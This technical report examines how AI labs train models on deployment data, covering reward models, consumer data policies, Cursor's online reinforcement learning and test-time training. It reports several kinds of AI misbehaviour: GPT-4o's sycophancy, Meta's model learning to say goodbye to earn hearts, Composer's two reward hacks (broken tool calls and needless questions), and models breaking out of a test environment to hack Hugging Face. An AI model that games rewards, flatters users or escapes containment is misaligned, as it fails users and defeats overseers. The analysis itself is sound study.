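The reward model gives each reply y in a conversation x a score r(x, y). Training adjusts the scores so that they predict the annotators' choices through this formula:

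P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,A) − r(x,B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Once the reward model works, developers can use it to train the chat model on replies that no annotator has seen.

Meta used this process to fix a model that often answered in English when people wrote to it in Hindi. It collected these failures from live traffic, built training examples from them, and gathered extra comparisons to correct the reward model's bias towards English. The failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Users who got English replies had to wait for a later version, but the fix then reached every Hindi speaker using the model, whereas a note in one user's memory would have helped only that user.

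Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement over the model they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. These gains can't all be attributed to training on records of use, because Meta added image generation during the same period and some of the training replies came from a larger model that it never deployed.

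In a more controlled comparison, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one checkpoint by reinforcement learning, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. Use per person was 10.6% higher for the copy trained on recent conversations. This is good evidence that fresh records are more useful for training than old ones, although higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean the character is more capable.

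Specializing in social chat also made the model worse at mathematics and programming. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the general model Meta had started from. On a test of basic programming it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. Meta could accept these lower scores because its product was for conversation, but a lab that sells a coding agent could not.

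### Whose conversations the labs may use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat consumers differently from businesses in using data for training. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, whether free or paid. OpenAI excludes business and education workspaces, as well as the API, through which developers build its models into their own products. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* reported essentially the same division in December 2024, so OpenAI's defaults changed little over the period.

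OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it". This is stronger evidence of adoption than a policy that only permits such training. The same policy covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has a separate setting for training on the full environments it works in. If a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Business customers can opt in, and OpenAI invites API customers to share their inputs, outputs and evaluation data.

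Anthropic changed its policy the most. Before August 2025, it trained on consumers' conversations only if the user explicitly agreed. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the new policy as opt-out, meaning Anthropic may use the data unless the user turns the setting off. Anthropic gave existing users until 8 October to choose (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions on those accounts, but not Claude for Work, government and education customers, or the API.

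Anthropic told users that their data would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. For users who allow training, it also extended data retention from 30 days to five years, so a conversation from 2025 could help train a model in 2030. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that even when users refuse, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its Safeguards team uses to enforce its rules.

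Human reviewers were already reading and annotating Gemini conversations under Google's November 2024 terms, when the activity setting was on by default for adults. PPC Land's *Google Gemini now learns from your chats unless you turn it off* reports that from 2 September 2025 Google would use a sample of chats and uploaded files for training unless users turned this off. Google's August 2026 *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that Google trains generative models on saved activity and that reviewers suggest better responses for its models to learn from. Temporary chats are exempt, recordings of a user's voice are exempt by default, and work or school accounts may have different terms.

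Because of these exclusions, OpenAI and Anthropic can't by default train on the records that a model could probably learn the most from about skilled work. These are the records of businesses such as law firms and banks, including what their experts changed and why. Consumer chats are plentiful, but many are casual and few show whether the advice worked. Coding sessions on personal accounts are an important exception, because they can contain a long series of actions followed by a test that passes or fails. This may be why Anthropic included Claude Code in its new terms, although the company did not give that reason.

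### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

User ratings are much cheaper than judgments from trained annotators, so labs have good reason to use them as a reward. OpenAI had already used ratings to train ChatGPT, and in April 2025 it added another reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The resulting update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, became the best-known failure of learning from users.

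OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

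The update generally did well in tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

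The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery will probably do well on the first two, because both measure approval.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May described several changes, including the new thumbs reward, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not compare the model with one trained without the thumbs reward. User ratings are a likely cause, but without that comparison nobody outside the company can say how much of the change they caused.

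Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results looked good. Because OpenAI still released models as separate checkpoints, it could limit the damage by restoring the previous one in about a day.

### What happens when hearts become a reward

Meta tested the same idea in a more controlled experiment. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. Meta chose hearts because users who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Thumbs-up predicted this less strongly.

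They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts. In all three, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety had a weight of 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
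| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains look smaller in absolute terms. A 28% rise takes hearts from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million replies. The 9.7% rise is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many.

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one, so the model learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Users also rarely reward a refusal, even a correct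 one, so the reward for hearts conflicted with the reward for safety.

Predicted hearts were more useful for testing models than for training them. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts once real users had the models. Han and colleagues suggest using the score alongside other checks to screen new releases. That seems sensible as long as the model being screened was not trained on the score, since such training could break the correlation.

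Nie and colleagues trained models to predict how users would react to Meta's AI characters, including whether they would continue the chat within ten minutes. They found these predictions unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, partly because users tend to ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer. Rewarding those reactions teaches a model to answer at length without asking. Meta used two of the predictions, only to help rank candidate replies.

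Rewards based on annotators' judgments can also mislead training. The reward model scored version 12 of the character model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations with users, an unusually high rate, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. Version 12 used far more emojis, and people who chatted with it used it 2.9% less. Meta had trained it to raise its reward model scores past the point where those scores were reliable. Meta then tried to keep the win rate on user conversations below 65%, and engagement rose again in the next three versions.

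### Learning from what users write back

A user's next message often shows what was good or bad about a reply, which a heart or a thumbs-down does not. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, analysed WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of messages, users retried an earlier request with feedback, such as a clarification or complaint. Only 1.25% of messages were praise.

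Their main method turns a user's complaint into a training example. Suppose a user asks how to start drawing every day, then asks for statistics to back up the advice. A model rewrites its first answer to include statistics and is then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. A second method uses a summary of the user's past conversations to judge which of 64 possible answers would suit that user best.

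Jin and colleagues started with a small Llama model whose answers beat ChatGPT's original ones in 32.5% of comparisons, according to an AI judge. Training it on rewritten answers guided by users' feedback raised this to 52.0%, while a control model trained on answers rewritten without the feedback reached 46.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on real requests, and the feedback added about six points.

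Most of the gain depended on filtering out bad examples, because some feedback was harmful or contradicted the user's own earlier request. The method gained 23.4 points with the filter and only 2.5 without it. Data from 1,268 people also worked better than a similar amount from ten.

The experiment also tested ability, using simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong but did not correct it. Training on these exchanges raised the model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, with gains extending to science questions. However, the simulated users relied on error labels from human annotators, while a real student often can't tell which step is wrong.

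The model learned from a fixed set of old conversations rather than in a live product. The researchers had replaced ChatGPT's answers in those conversations with ones written by Llama. They expect larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users, but left that to future work.

### Staff as users

Labs can also learn from their own employees, whose work isn't covered by the consumer terms. An engineer who uses a coding agent all day produces long records of difficult tasks, and a colleague can ask the engineer why a change was wrong. These records would avoid much of the problem with business data, at least for software and AI research.

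Meta already does something similar with chat. It gives each character model to outside data vendors, its own user researchers and content specialists, then trains on their conversations as well as the public's. Internal testing produced most of the early progress. Before the public launch, the rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7. A company can therefore improve a model with records from a small group it chooses, though chatting with a character is very different from months of engineering.

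It is harder to tell from outside whether labs train on their own engineers' agent sessions. Axios noted in 2024 that OpenAI, like most of its competitors, did not disclose exactly what data it trained on, and customer privacy policies would not show whether a lab trains on its employees' work.

### Frequent releases as a substitute for live learning

If each model is trained on records of how people used the last one, and new models arrive often enough, a lab could argue that it already has continual learning. Releases have been fairly frequent for some time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. Meta's eight public character models came about five weeks apart, and Google's four Gemini releases in late 2026 came roughly a month apart. These intervals are only loosely comparable, because an update to a chatbot's personality is a much smaller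 step than a new flagship model.

The argument is strongest on forgetting. Meta trained its reward models on old and new data together, which limits catastrophic forgetting. The December 2024 reward model predicted annotators' choices in September's data slightly better than the September model had (74.2% compared with 72.5%). Nie and colleagues also describe training the chat model from the original Llama weights, so mainly the data accumulates from one version to the next. A lab can inspect that data and remove bad material before training again.

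But even a lag of a few weeks can make a reward model much less accurate. September's reward model was right on 72.5% of its own batch but only 57.2% of the batch that ended on 18 October, where guessing would score 50%. Annotators' preferences, the conversations or the chat model's replies had changed enough in under a month to cause the drop. The lag can be much longer for flagship models, as it was for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

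Release dates also don't show how much a new model learned from use. Google, for example, credited its faster pace to AI systems that help develop later models. In Meta's process, people rather than the model decided that Hindi was a problem, collected the failures and designed the fix, whereas an employee might notice and correct their own mistakes.

Frequent releases therefore count as deployment-time learning when they include training on records of use, but they are a poor substitute for learning on the job. Everyone gets the updated model, but the updates come late, leave out most business users' records, and are unlikely to reflect what one editor wants from her clips. Cursor has cut the delay to about five hours, which keeps the data fresh but leaves much less time to check whether the model has learned to flatter users.

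## Reinforcement learning on live user interactions

In online reinforcement learning, a company serves a model, scores its behaviour by how users react, updates its weights, and repeats the process with the new version. Cursor has done this in its code editor with Tab, a model that suggests small edits as a programmer types, and Composer, a coding agent. Both became better suited to what users wanted, but Cursor has not reported that either gained a new ability from live training. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the Grok models the two companies built together were trained on Cursor's records in large batches.

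### When to show a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. If she renames a variable on one line, Tab may suggest the same change three lines down, and she accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The model runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that it handles over 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes no model could predict what the user will do next. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, dealt with this in 2022 by using a second, much simpler model. This model scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that users would probably reject.

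Jain explains the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will show suggestions above that threshold and hold back the rest. Cursor can move the threshold by changing the rewards. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, for example, would set it at 50%. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump to another part of the code and suggest more there.

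### The policy gradient

Nobody tells the model what p is. It has to learn from individual acceptances and rejections, and Cursor turns these into changes in the weights with a policy gradient. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, and here the policy is the Tab model. Jain gives the standard formula:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action (a particular suggestion, or none), θ stands for the model's weights, and π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s. R is the reward for one action, and J is the average reward. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The formula multiplies this direction by the reward and averages over many requests, so actions with a positive reward become more likely and those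 with a negative reward less likely.

A toy case makes this easier to follow. Suppose there is only one possible suggestion, the model shows it with probability q, and a single weight controls q through the usual S-shaped curve, q = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The average update to that weight works out as:

q(1 − q)(p − 0.25)

If the model shows the suggestion half the time and users accept it 40% of the time, the average update is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, so the model will show it more often. If users accept it only 10% of the time, the average update is −0.0375, so the model will show it less.

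Updates from single reactions are much noisier than these averages. In the 40% case, one acceptance moves the weight by 0.375, ten times the average update, and one rejection moves it by −0.125, which is the wrong direction. The updates average out to the right direction only over many requests, which Tab has. The model also has to behave somewhat randomly. If it never showed the suggestion in the toy case, q would be zero, so the update would be zero, and the model would never learn to show it even if users came to want it.

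### Why old records go stale

The formula works only with on-policy data, meaning actions taken by the model that Cursor is training. After an update, the existing records come from the previous model.

In the toy case, suppose training has cut how often the model shows the 10% suggestion from half the time to one time in ten. The old records still contain many rejections from when the suggestion was common. Training on them as if they were new would keep discouraging a suggestion that the model has mostly stopped making. The old records also contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new model would make. Developers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to old actions that the new model is also likely to take, but the correction becomes less reliable as the two models' behaviour becomes more different.

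Cursor quickly releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions to it. In September 2025, it took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and gather the data for the next training step. By comparison, Meta released its character models about five weeks apart.

### Fewer interruptions from Tab

The Tab model that Cursor trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

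Cursor does not report the original acceptance rate. If it was 25%, users would have accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model and rejected 750. In the same time, the new model would make 790 suggestions, of which users would accept about 253 and reject about 537. Programmers would get about the same help with over 200 fewer interruptions. This improves the product, but the improvement comes from selecting better when to make a suggestion, and is not evidence that Tab can now predict edits it used to get wrong.

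An open-source project, RLinf, tried to reproduce the method a month later. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the developers connected RLinf's training software to Continue, an open-source coding assistant. They changed Continue to report an acceptance when the user pressed Tab, and a rejection when ten seconds passed or the user made a different edit. But they did not have enough users, so they had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score each completion from 0 to 10 instead.

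With this substitute, a model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on a test set, passing the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-weight model from the same family. The comparison probably overstates the smaller model's ability, because the judge that scored the test had also supplied the training rewards, and its scores may simply reflect a certain style of completion. The project shows that other developers can build the loop, though finding enough users is harder.

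### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does whole tasks, such as fixing a bug across several files. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company continued pretraining an existing model and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the existing model was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that the main reinforcement learning took place in simulated coding sessions rather than live use, with tools that match Cursor's.

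Simulation works well for code because a developer can copy a project, let the model change it and run the tests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating its user, and that any model of a user introduces errors. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate the user.

Suppose an engineer asks Cursor's Composer agent to fix a login page. The agent edits three files. She keeps two of the edits, undoes the third and writes that it broke the logout button. Cursor's software on her computer records these reactions, usually within an hour of the edit. Cursor's servers combine them with billions of tokens from other people's sessions and convert the reactions into rewards. Cursor then uses these rewards to update all of the model's weights.

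The updated model could be worse in ways the rewards do not capture, so Cursor tests it, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint. The whole process takes about five hours, so by mid-afternoon the engineer could be using a model trained partly on her own complaint, although the complaint's effect would be tiny. Everyone who uses Composer through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model, gets the same new weights.

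The tests before each release also protect against declines like the one Meta's character models suffered in mathematics. Cursor has less to lose because it wants Composer to be good at software engineering and little else. Its researcher Federico Cassano defends this approach in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, arguing that a model's weights have limited capacity.

### What the A/B test measured

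Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether the 2.28% rise is relative or in percentage points. Changes this small are hard to distinguish from chance unless Cursor had a lot of data.

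Suppose 60% of edits stay in the codebase before live training. This is an assumption, because Cursor does not publish the figure. A relative rise of 2.28% would take it to about 61.4%, a difference δ of 0.0137. A common rule of thumb gives the number of edits needed in each arm of the test for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ² = 16 × 0.6 × 0.4/0.0137² ≈ 20,500

If the figure means percentage points, about 7,400 edits would be enough. In both cases the actual number needed is higher, because edits by the same person tend to be similar. A company with Cursor's traffic could still collect enough edits quickly, so the result may well be sound, but it would be easier to trust if the sample size were reported.

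It is much harder to tell whether any one five-hour cycle helped. If the gain had built up evenly over 20 checkpoints, each would have contributed a twentieth of it. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, detecting one step would take 400 times as many edits, or about eight million in each arm. Cursor can therefore check a new checkpoint for obvious damage before release, but it probably can't confirm that users prefer it to the previous one. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and requires large batches.

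### Two reward hacks and their repairs

Composer found at least two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls because they seemed to contain nothing to learn from. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

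Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task. A real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call effectively earns 0, because the example is discarded and has no effect on the weights. Training therefore pushes the model away from real attempts and towards broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, so a broken call earns −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for a real attempt.

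The second hack was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The reward did not discourage unnecessary questions, and the share of requests that led to an edit fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable.

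Both hacks rely on a reward structure like Tab's, in which showing nothing earns 0. Cursor deliberately gave Tab that option because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing. But a person who has asked an agent to fix a bug is worse off if the agent avoids attempting the fix.

The second hack could also have raised the share of edits that stay in a codebase while reducing the number that do. Suppose Composer gets 100 requests, and users keep 75% of its edits on the 70 easy ones and 25% on the 30 risky ones. If it attempts them all, 60 edits survive, a rate of 60%. If it responds to every risky request with a question instead, the rate rises to 75%, but only about 52 edits survive. The rate is therefore more informative when reported with the share of requests that led to an edit, which Cursor's A/B results don't include.

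Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also easier to detect. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work isn't done. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and that each hack shows developers a flaw to fix in the training setup.

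This argument is convincing for the two hacks they describe. Both came from flaws in how Cursor counted, and users were plainly getting less than they had asked for. It is weaker where users themselves reward the wrong thing, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o update. Programmers are probably harder to flatter than people in a chat, because the code either runs or fails. But an edit can stay in a codebase because nobody has noticed its security flaw, and if the reward is assigned within the hour, that edit will count as a success.

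### A better fit or a new ability

Composer is the clearest example of the fourth grade of evidence, a product that changes weights from live use. Whether it also reaches the fifth, a measured gain in capability, depends on how one interprets the A/B results. Users may be keeping more of Composer's edits because it writes correct code for problems it used to fail, because it matches their style more closely, or because it leaves alone the files they did not mention. Shorter waiting times help users but are not evidence of greater ability. The A/B metrics also probably overlap with the signals that Cursor trains on, and a model usually improves on whatever its developer rewards.

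A test on fixed tasks could separate these explanations. Cursor could compare a checkpoint from before live training with one from after several weeks of it, with no other changes between them, on problems that the first one fails. It has not published such a comparison. Composer 2.5 scored 11 points higher than Composer 2 on CursorBench, a gain that Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributed to larger-scale training, harder simulated environments and new learning methods.

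Jackson and colleagues had two plans that might take live training further. One was to tailor Composer to particular organizations, which suits live training because the data comes from the people the model will serve. A bank, for example, could get a model that had learned its coding conventions. But the bank would have far fewer sessions than Cursor as a whole, so small improvements would be harder to distinguish from noise.

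Cursor's other plan was to learn from longer tasks. An agent that works alone for several hours gets less feedback, but the user judges a finished result rather than a single edit, which is closer to judging the agent's ability. Longer tasks would be hard to fit into the five-hour cycle, though. If a task takes four hours and the user looks at the result the next morning, Cursor may have released several new checkpoints by then, in which case the data would no longer be on-policy.

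### After SpaceX bought Cursor

In April 2026, Cursor and SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's xAI was then called, announced a partnership to train models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. The price was $60 billion, according to Moon's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026). In its announcement, Cursor (2026) stressed access to SpaceX's computing power. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that the companies have since combined their product and model teams. At the end of November, the AI unit, now called SpaceXSI, renamed the editor Grok Build, but users can still choose other companies' models, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

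The purchase formally brought the live training loop inside a frontier lab. A week before the deal closed, Cursor still said on its product page that it was shipping an improved Composer checkpoint several times a day. By early November, the model menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page listed Grok and no longer listed Composer. This is poor evidence that Cursor had dropped the model, let alone stopped the training process, and Cursor had said earlier in the year that it would keep releasing models of Composer's size. It is unclear whether the loop is still running.

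Grok has been trained on data from Cursor. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that training included trillions of tokens of records showing how people and agents work with code. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that Grok 4.6 had supplemental training on anonymized Cursor workflow data. That training used data from as late as June, and the model came out on 12 August, so the newest records were at least six weeks old. This is batch training on logged use, and Grok's reinforcement learning took place in environments that the developers had built. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours, but does not mention learning from live users.

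SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which European rules require, states that the model "is also continuously refined on new data" after June 2026. It doesn't give the method, so the statement could equally describe reinforcement learning on live user interactions or occasional fine-tuning. The model card refers to a "final deployed checkpoint", which suggests that the model stays fixed.

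Practical obstacles might keep Grok from using the loop. SpaceXSI sells Grok through its own API and several resellers, where it can't see whether a user kept an edit. It also promotes Grok for legal and office work, where a bad answer may go unnoticed for weeks. Combining the companies' data has also already caused concern. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports on an internal inquiry that began while Cursor was developing Grok Bot, a personal agent, for SpaceX.

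### Other labs and OpenAI's August pause

Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labelers, and released a new model only every few months. This is a competitor's description, but it matches what the larger labs have disclosed. OpenAI used user ratings in separate updates to GPT-4o. Anthropic has promised not to change the weights behind a model ID, which would rule out swapping checkpoints several times a day under the same ID. A lab could still be doing reinforcement learning on a small share of its live traffic without disclosing it.

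Smaller companies also use feedback without automating it. Cognition, which makes a coding agent that competes with Cursor, gave a small group of users an unfinished model, according to *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. The model beat its predecessor on a coding benchmark but tended to overthink and to check its own work too often. Cognition planned to use the group's feedback to adjust these habits during further training. This method is slower than Cursor's, and people decide which complaints matter.

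In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on "our latest models intended for deployment". The phrase refers to models OpenAI planned to release, not to the source of their training data, so the pause is not evidence of live training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the company acted because its models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

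The precautions also suggest that OpenAI was training agents on simulated tasks rather than on live user interactions. According to OpenAI's later account, it strengthened the isolation of its training environments, their network controls and its monitoring during the pause, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer. These steps make sense for agents that practise on simulated tasks, but they would do little to stop a model from learning bad habits from its customers.

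### Training an agent by talking to it

Researchers have also built open systems for live training. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains agents on what follows each of their actions, such as a reply from the user, the output of a program or a change on the screen. It claims that no existing system for training agents learned from these results live. That claim looks too strong given Composer, whose loop Cursor made public in the same month, but *OpenClaw-RL* covers a wider range of agents, including personal ones that run on a user's own device.

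*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds of signal that the system extracts. Suppose an agent edits a configuration file and the user replies, "You should have made a backup first." A judge model turns the reply into a low score for the action, similar to Cursor's rewards. The reply also contains an instruction, which the score doesn't capture. To use it, the system works out how the model would have acted if it had seen the advice beforehand, then trains the model towards acting that way without the advice. A separate server does this work, so the agent can keep answering while its weights are updated.

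The second signal matters a great deal if an agent has only one user. One arm of Cursor's comparison would take 20,500 reactions, and someone who reacts to 50 edits a day would need more than a year to supply them. Scores alone would therefore be a very slow way to make small improvements for one person, while a single explicit correction can identify a large improvement. But that correction may be careless or wrong, and it could change the weights without other users' reactions to balance it.

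## Models whose weights change while they read

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it processes its input, whereas Cursor's live training changes Composer's weights between checkpoints. The model trains on the input itself, so nobody has to accept an edit or leave a rating. Researchers have used the method to help models handle long texts and to solve individual hard problems. In both cases they normally discard the changed weights afterwards, so nothing carries over to the next task.

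### A memory that corrects its own errors

Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every token, so each new token costs more to process as the text gets longer. A layer can instead keep a matrix M of fixed size and adjust it so that multiplying M by a key k gives roughly the matching value v. After each token, the layer moves M against the error:

M ← M − η(Mk − v)kᵀ

This is one step of gradient descent, of size η, on half the squared error.

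Suppose M is a single number that starts at 0, the key is 1, the value is 2 and η is 0.5. The memory's first output is 0, which is 2 too low, so the update moves M to 1. If the same pair appears again, the output is 1 too low and M moves to 1.5. Further repeats bring M closer to 2. Linear attention with the same step size would add 1 each time, whatever M already contains, so M would go to 1, then 2, then 3.

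Real keys are lists of numbers, and stored pairs can interfere with each other. Suppose M is the row [2, 0], which gives 2 for the key (1, 0). Storing 3.2 under the key (0, 1) changes M to [2, 1.6], and the first key still gives 2. Storing 3.2 under (0.6, 0.8) instead, which overlaps with the first key, changes M to [2.6, 0.8], and the first key now gives 2.6. This forgetting gets harder to avoid as the text gets longer while the matrix stays the same size.

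### Test-time training layers

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced attention with layers that each use a small model as memory. In one version the memory is a matrix, as above, and in the other it is a two-layer neural network, which can store more complicated relationships.

Only the memory weights change while the full network reads, and they start from the same values for every text. The developers train the rest of the network before release, including the parts that turn each token into a key and a value, so the network learns what to store.

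Updating after each token is slow because each update has to wait for the one before. Sun and colleagues therefore process tokens in groups of 16 and compute each group's updates in parallel. Larger groups are faster but less accurate. If a whole text forms one group, every update starts from the original weights, and the matrix version is the same as linear attention. Going from one group of 2,048 tokens to groups of 16 reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.7. With this and other changes, the perplexity of a model with 125 million weights fell from 15.2 to 11.1.

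The researchers tested models with up to 1.3 billion weights against a Transformer and against Mamba, which also compresses text into a memory of fixed size. With 2,000 tokens of context, the matrix version did about as well as both. At 8,000 tokens, both new versions beat Mamba. Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while predictions from the Transformer and both new versions kept improving up to 32,000. The neural-network version was slow in practice because it moved so much data in and out of the chip's memory.

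### Surprise, momentum and forgetting in Titans

Google researchers published a more elaborate design, Titans, at the end of 2024. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) treats the gradient of the memory's error as a measure of surprise. A token that the memory already predicts well produces a small gradient and hardly changes the memory, while an unexpected token changes it a lot.

Surprise alone can miss important material. If a document reports an accident and then explains the cause, the explanation may be less surprising than the accident but just as worth keeping. Titans therefore carries some of the earlier surprise forward, as momentum does in ordinary training. It also lets old memories fade:

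S ← βS − η∇ℓ

M ← (1 − α)M + S

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, S is the accumulated surprise, β sets how much of it carries forward, and α sets how much of the memory is erased. In the number example, with β at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the second appearance of the pair would bring M to 1.9 instead of 1.5, because momentum adds 0.5 and forgetting removes 0.1. The network computes new values of α, β and η for each token, so it can learn to clear the memory when the subject changes.

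Titans combines this memory with attention over a limited stretch of recent text. In the version that did best on long texts, the network retrieves what its memory holds about the current passage and places it beside the passage. Attention then selects what is useful.

The largest Titans model, with 760 million weights, averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense. A Transformer averaged 48.6%, and the best other model that combined attention with a compressed memory averaged 51.4%. Behrouz and colleagues report an average of 47.3% for Sun and colleagues' layers, but the eight scores they list average 49.4%, so Titans' lead over those layers is smaller than the reported average suggests.

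On a "needle in a haystack" test, Titans found a word hidden in 16,000 tokens of text 95% of the time, while Mamba 2, DeltaNet (which uses the matrix update above) and Sun and colleagues' layers never found it. The comparison did not include a Transformer with full attention, which usually does well on this kind of test. Titans also beat GPT-4 at reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents, but only Titans had been fine-tuned for the task.

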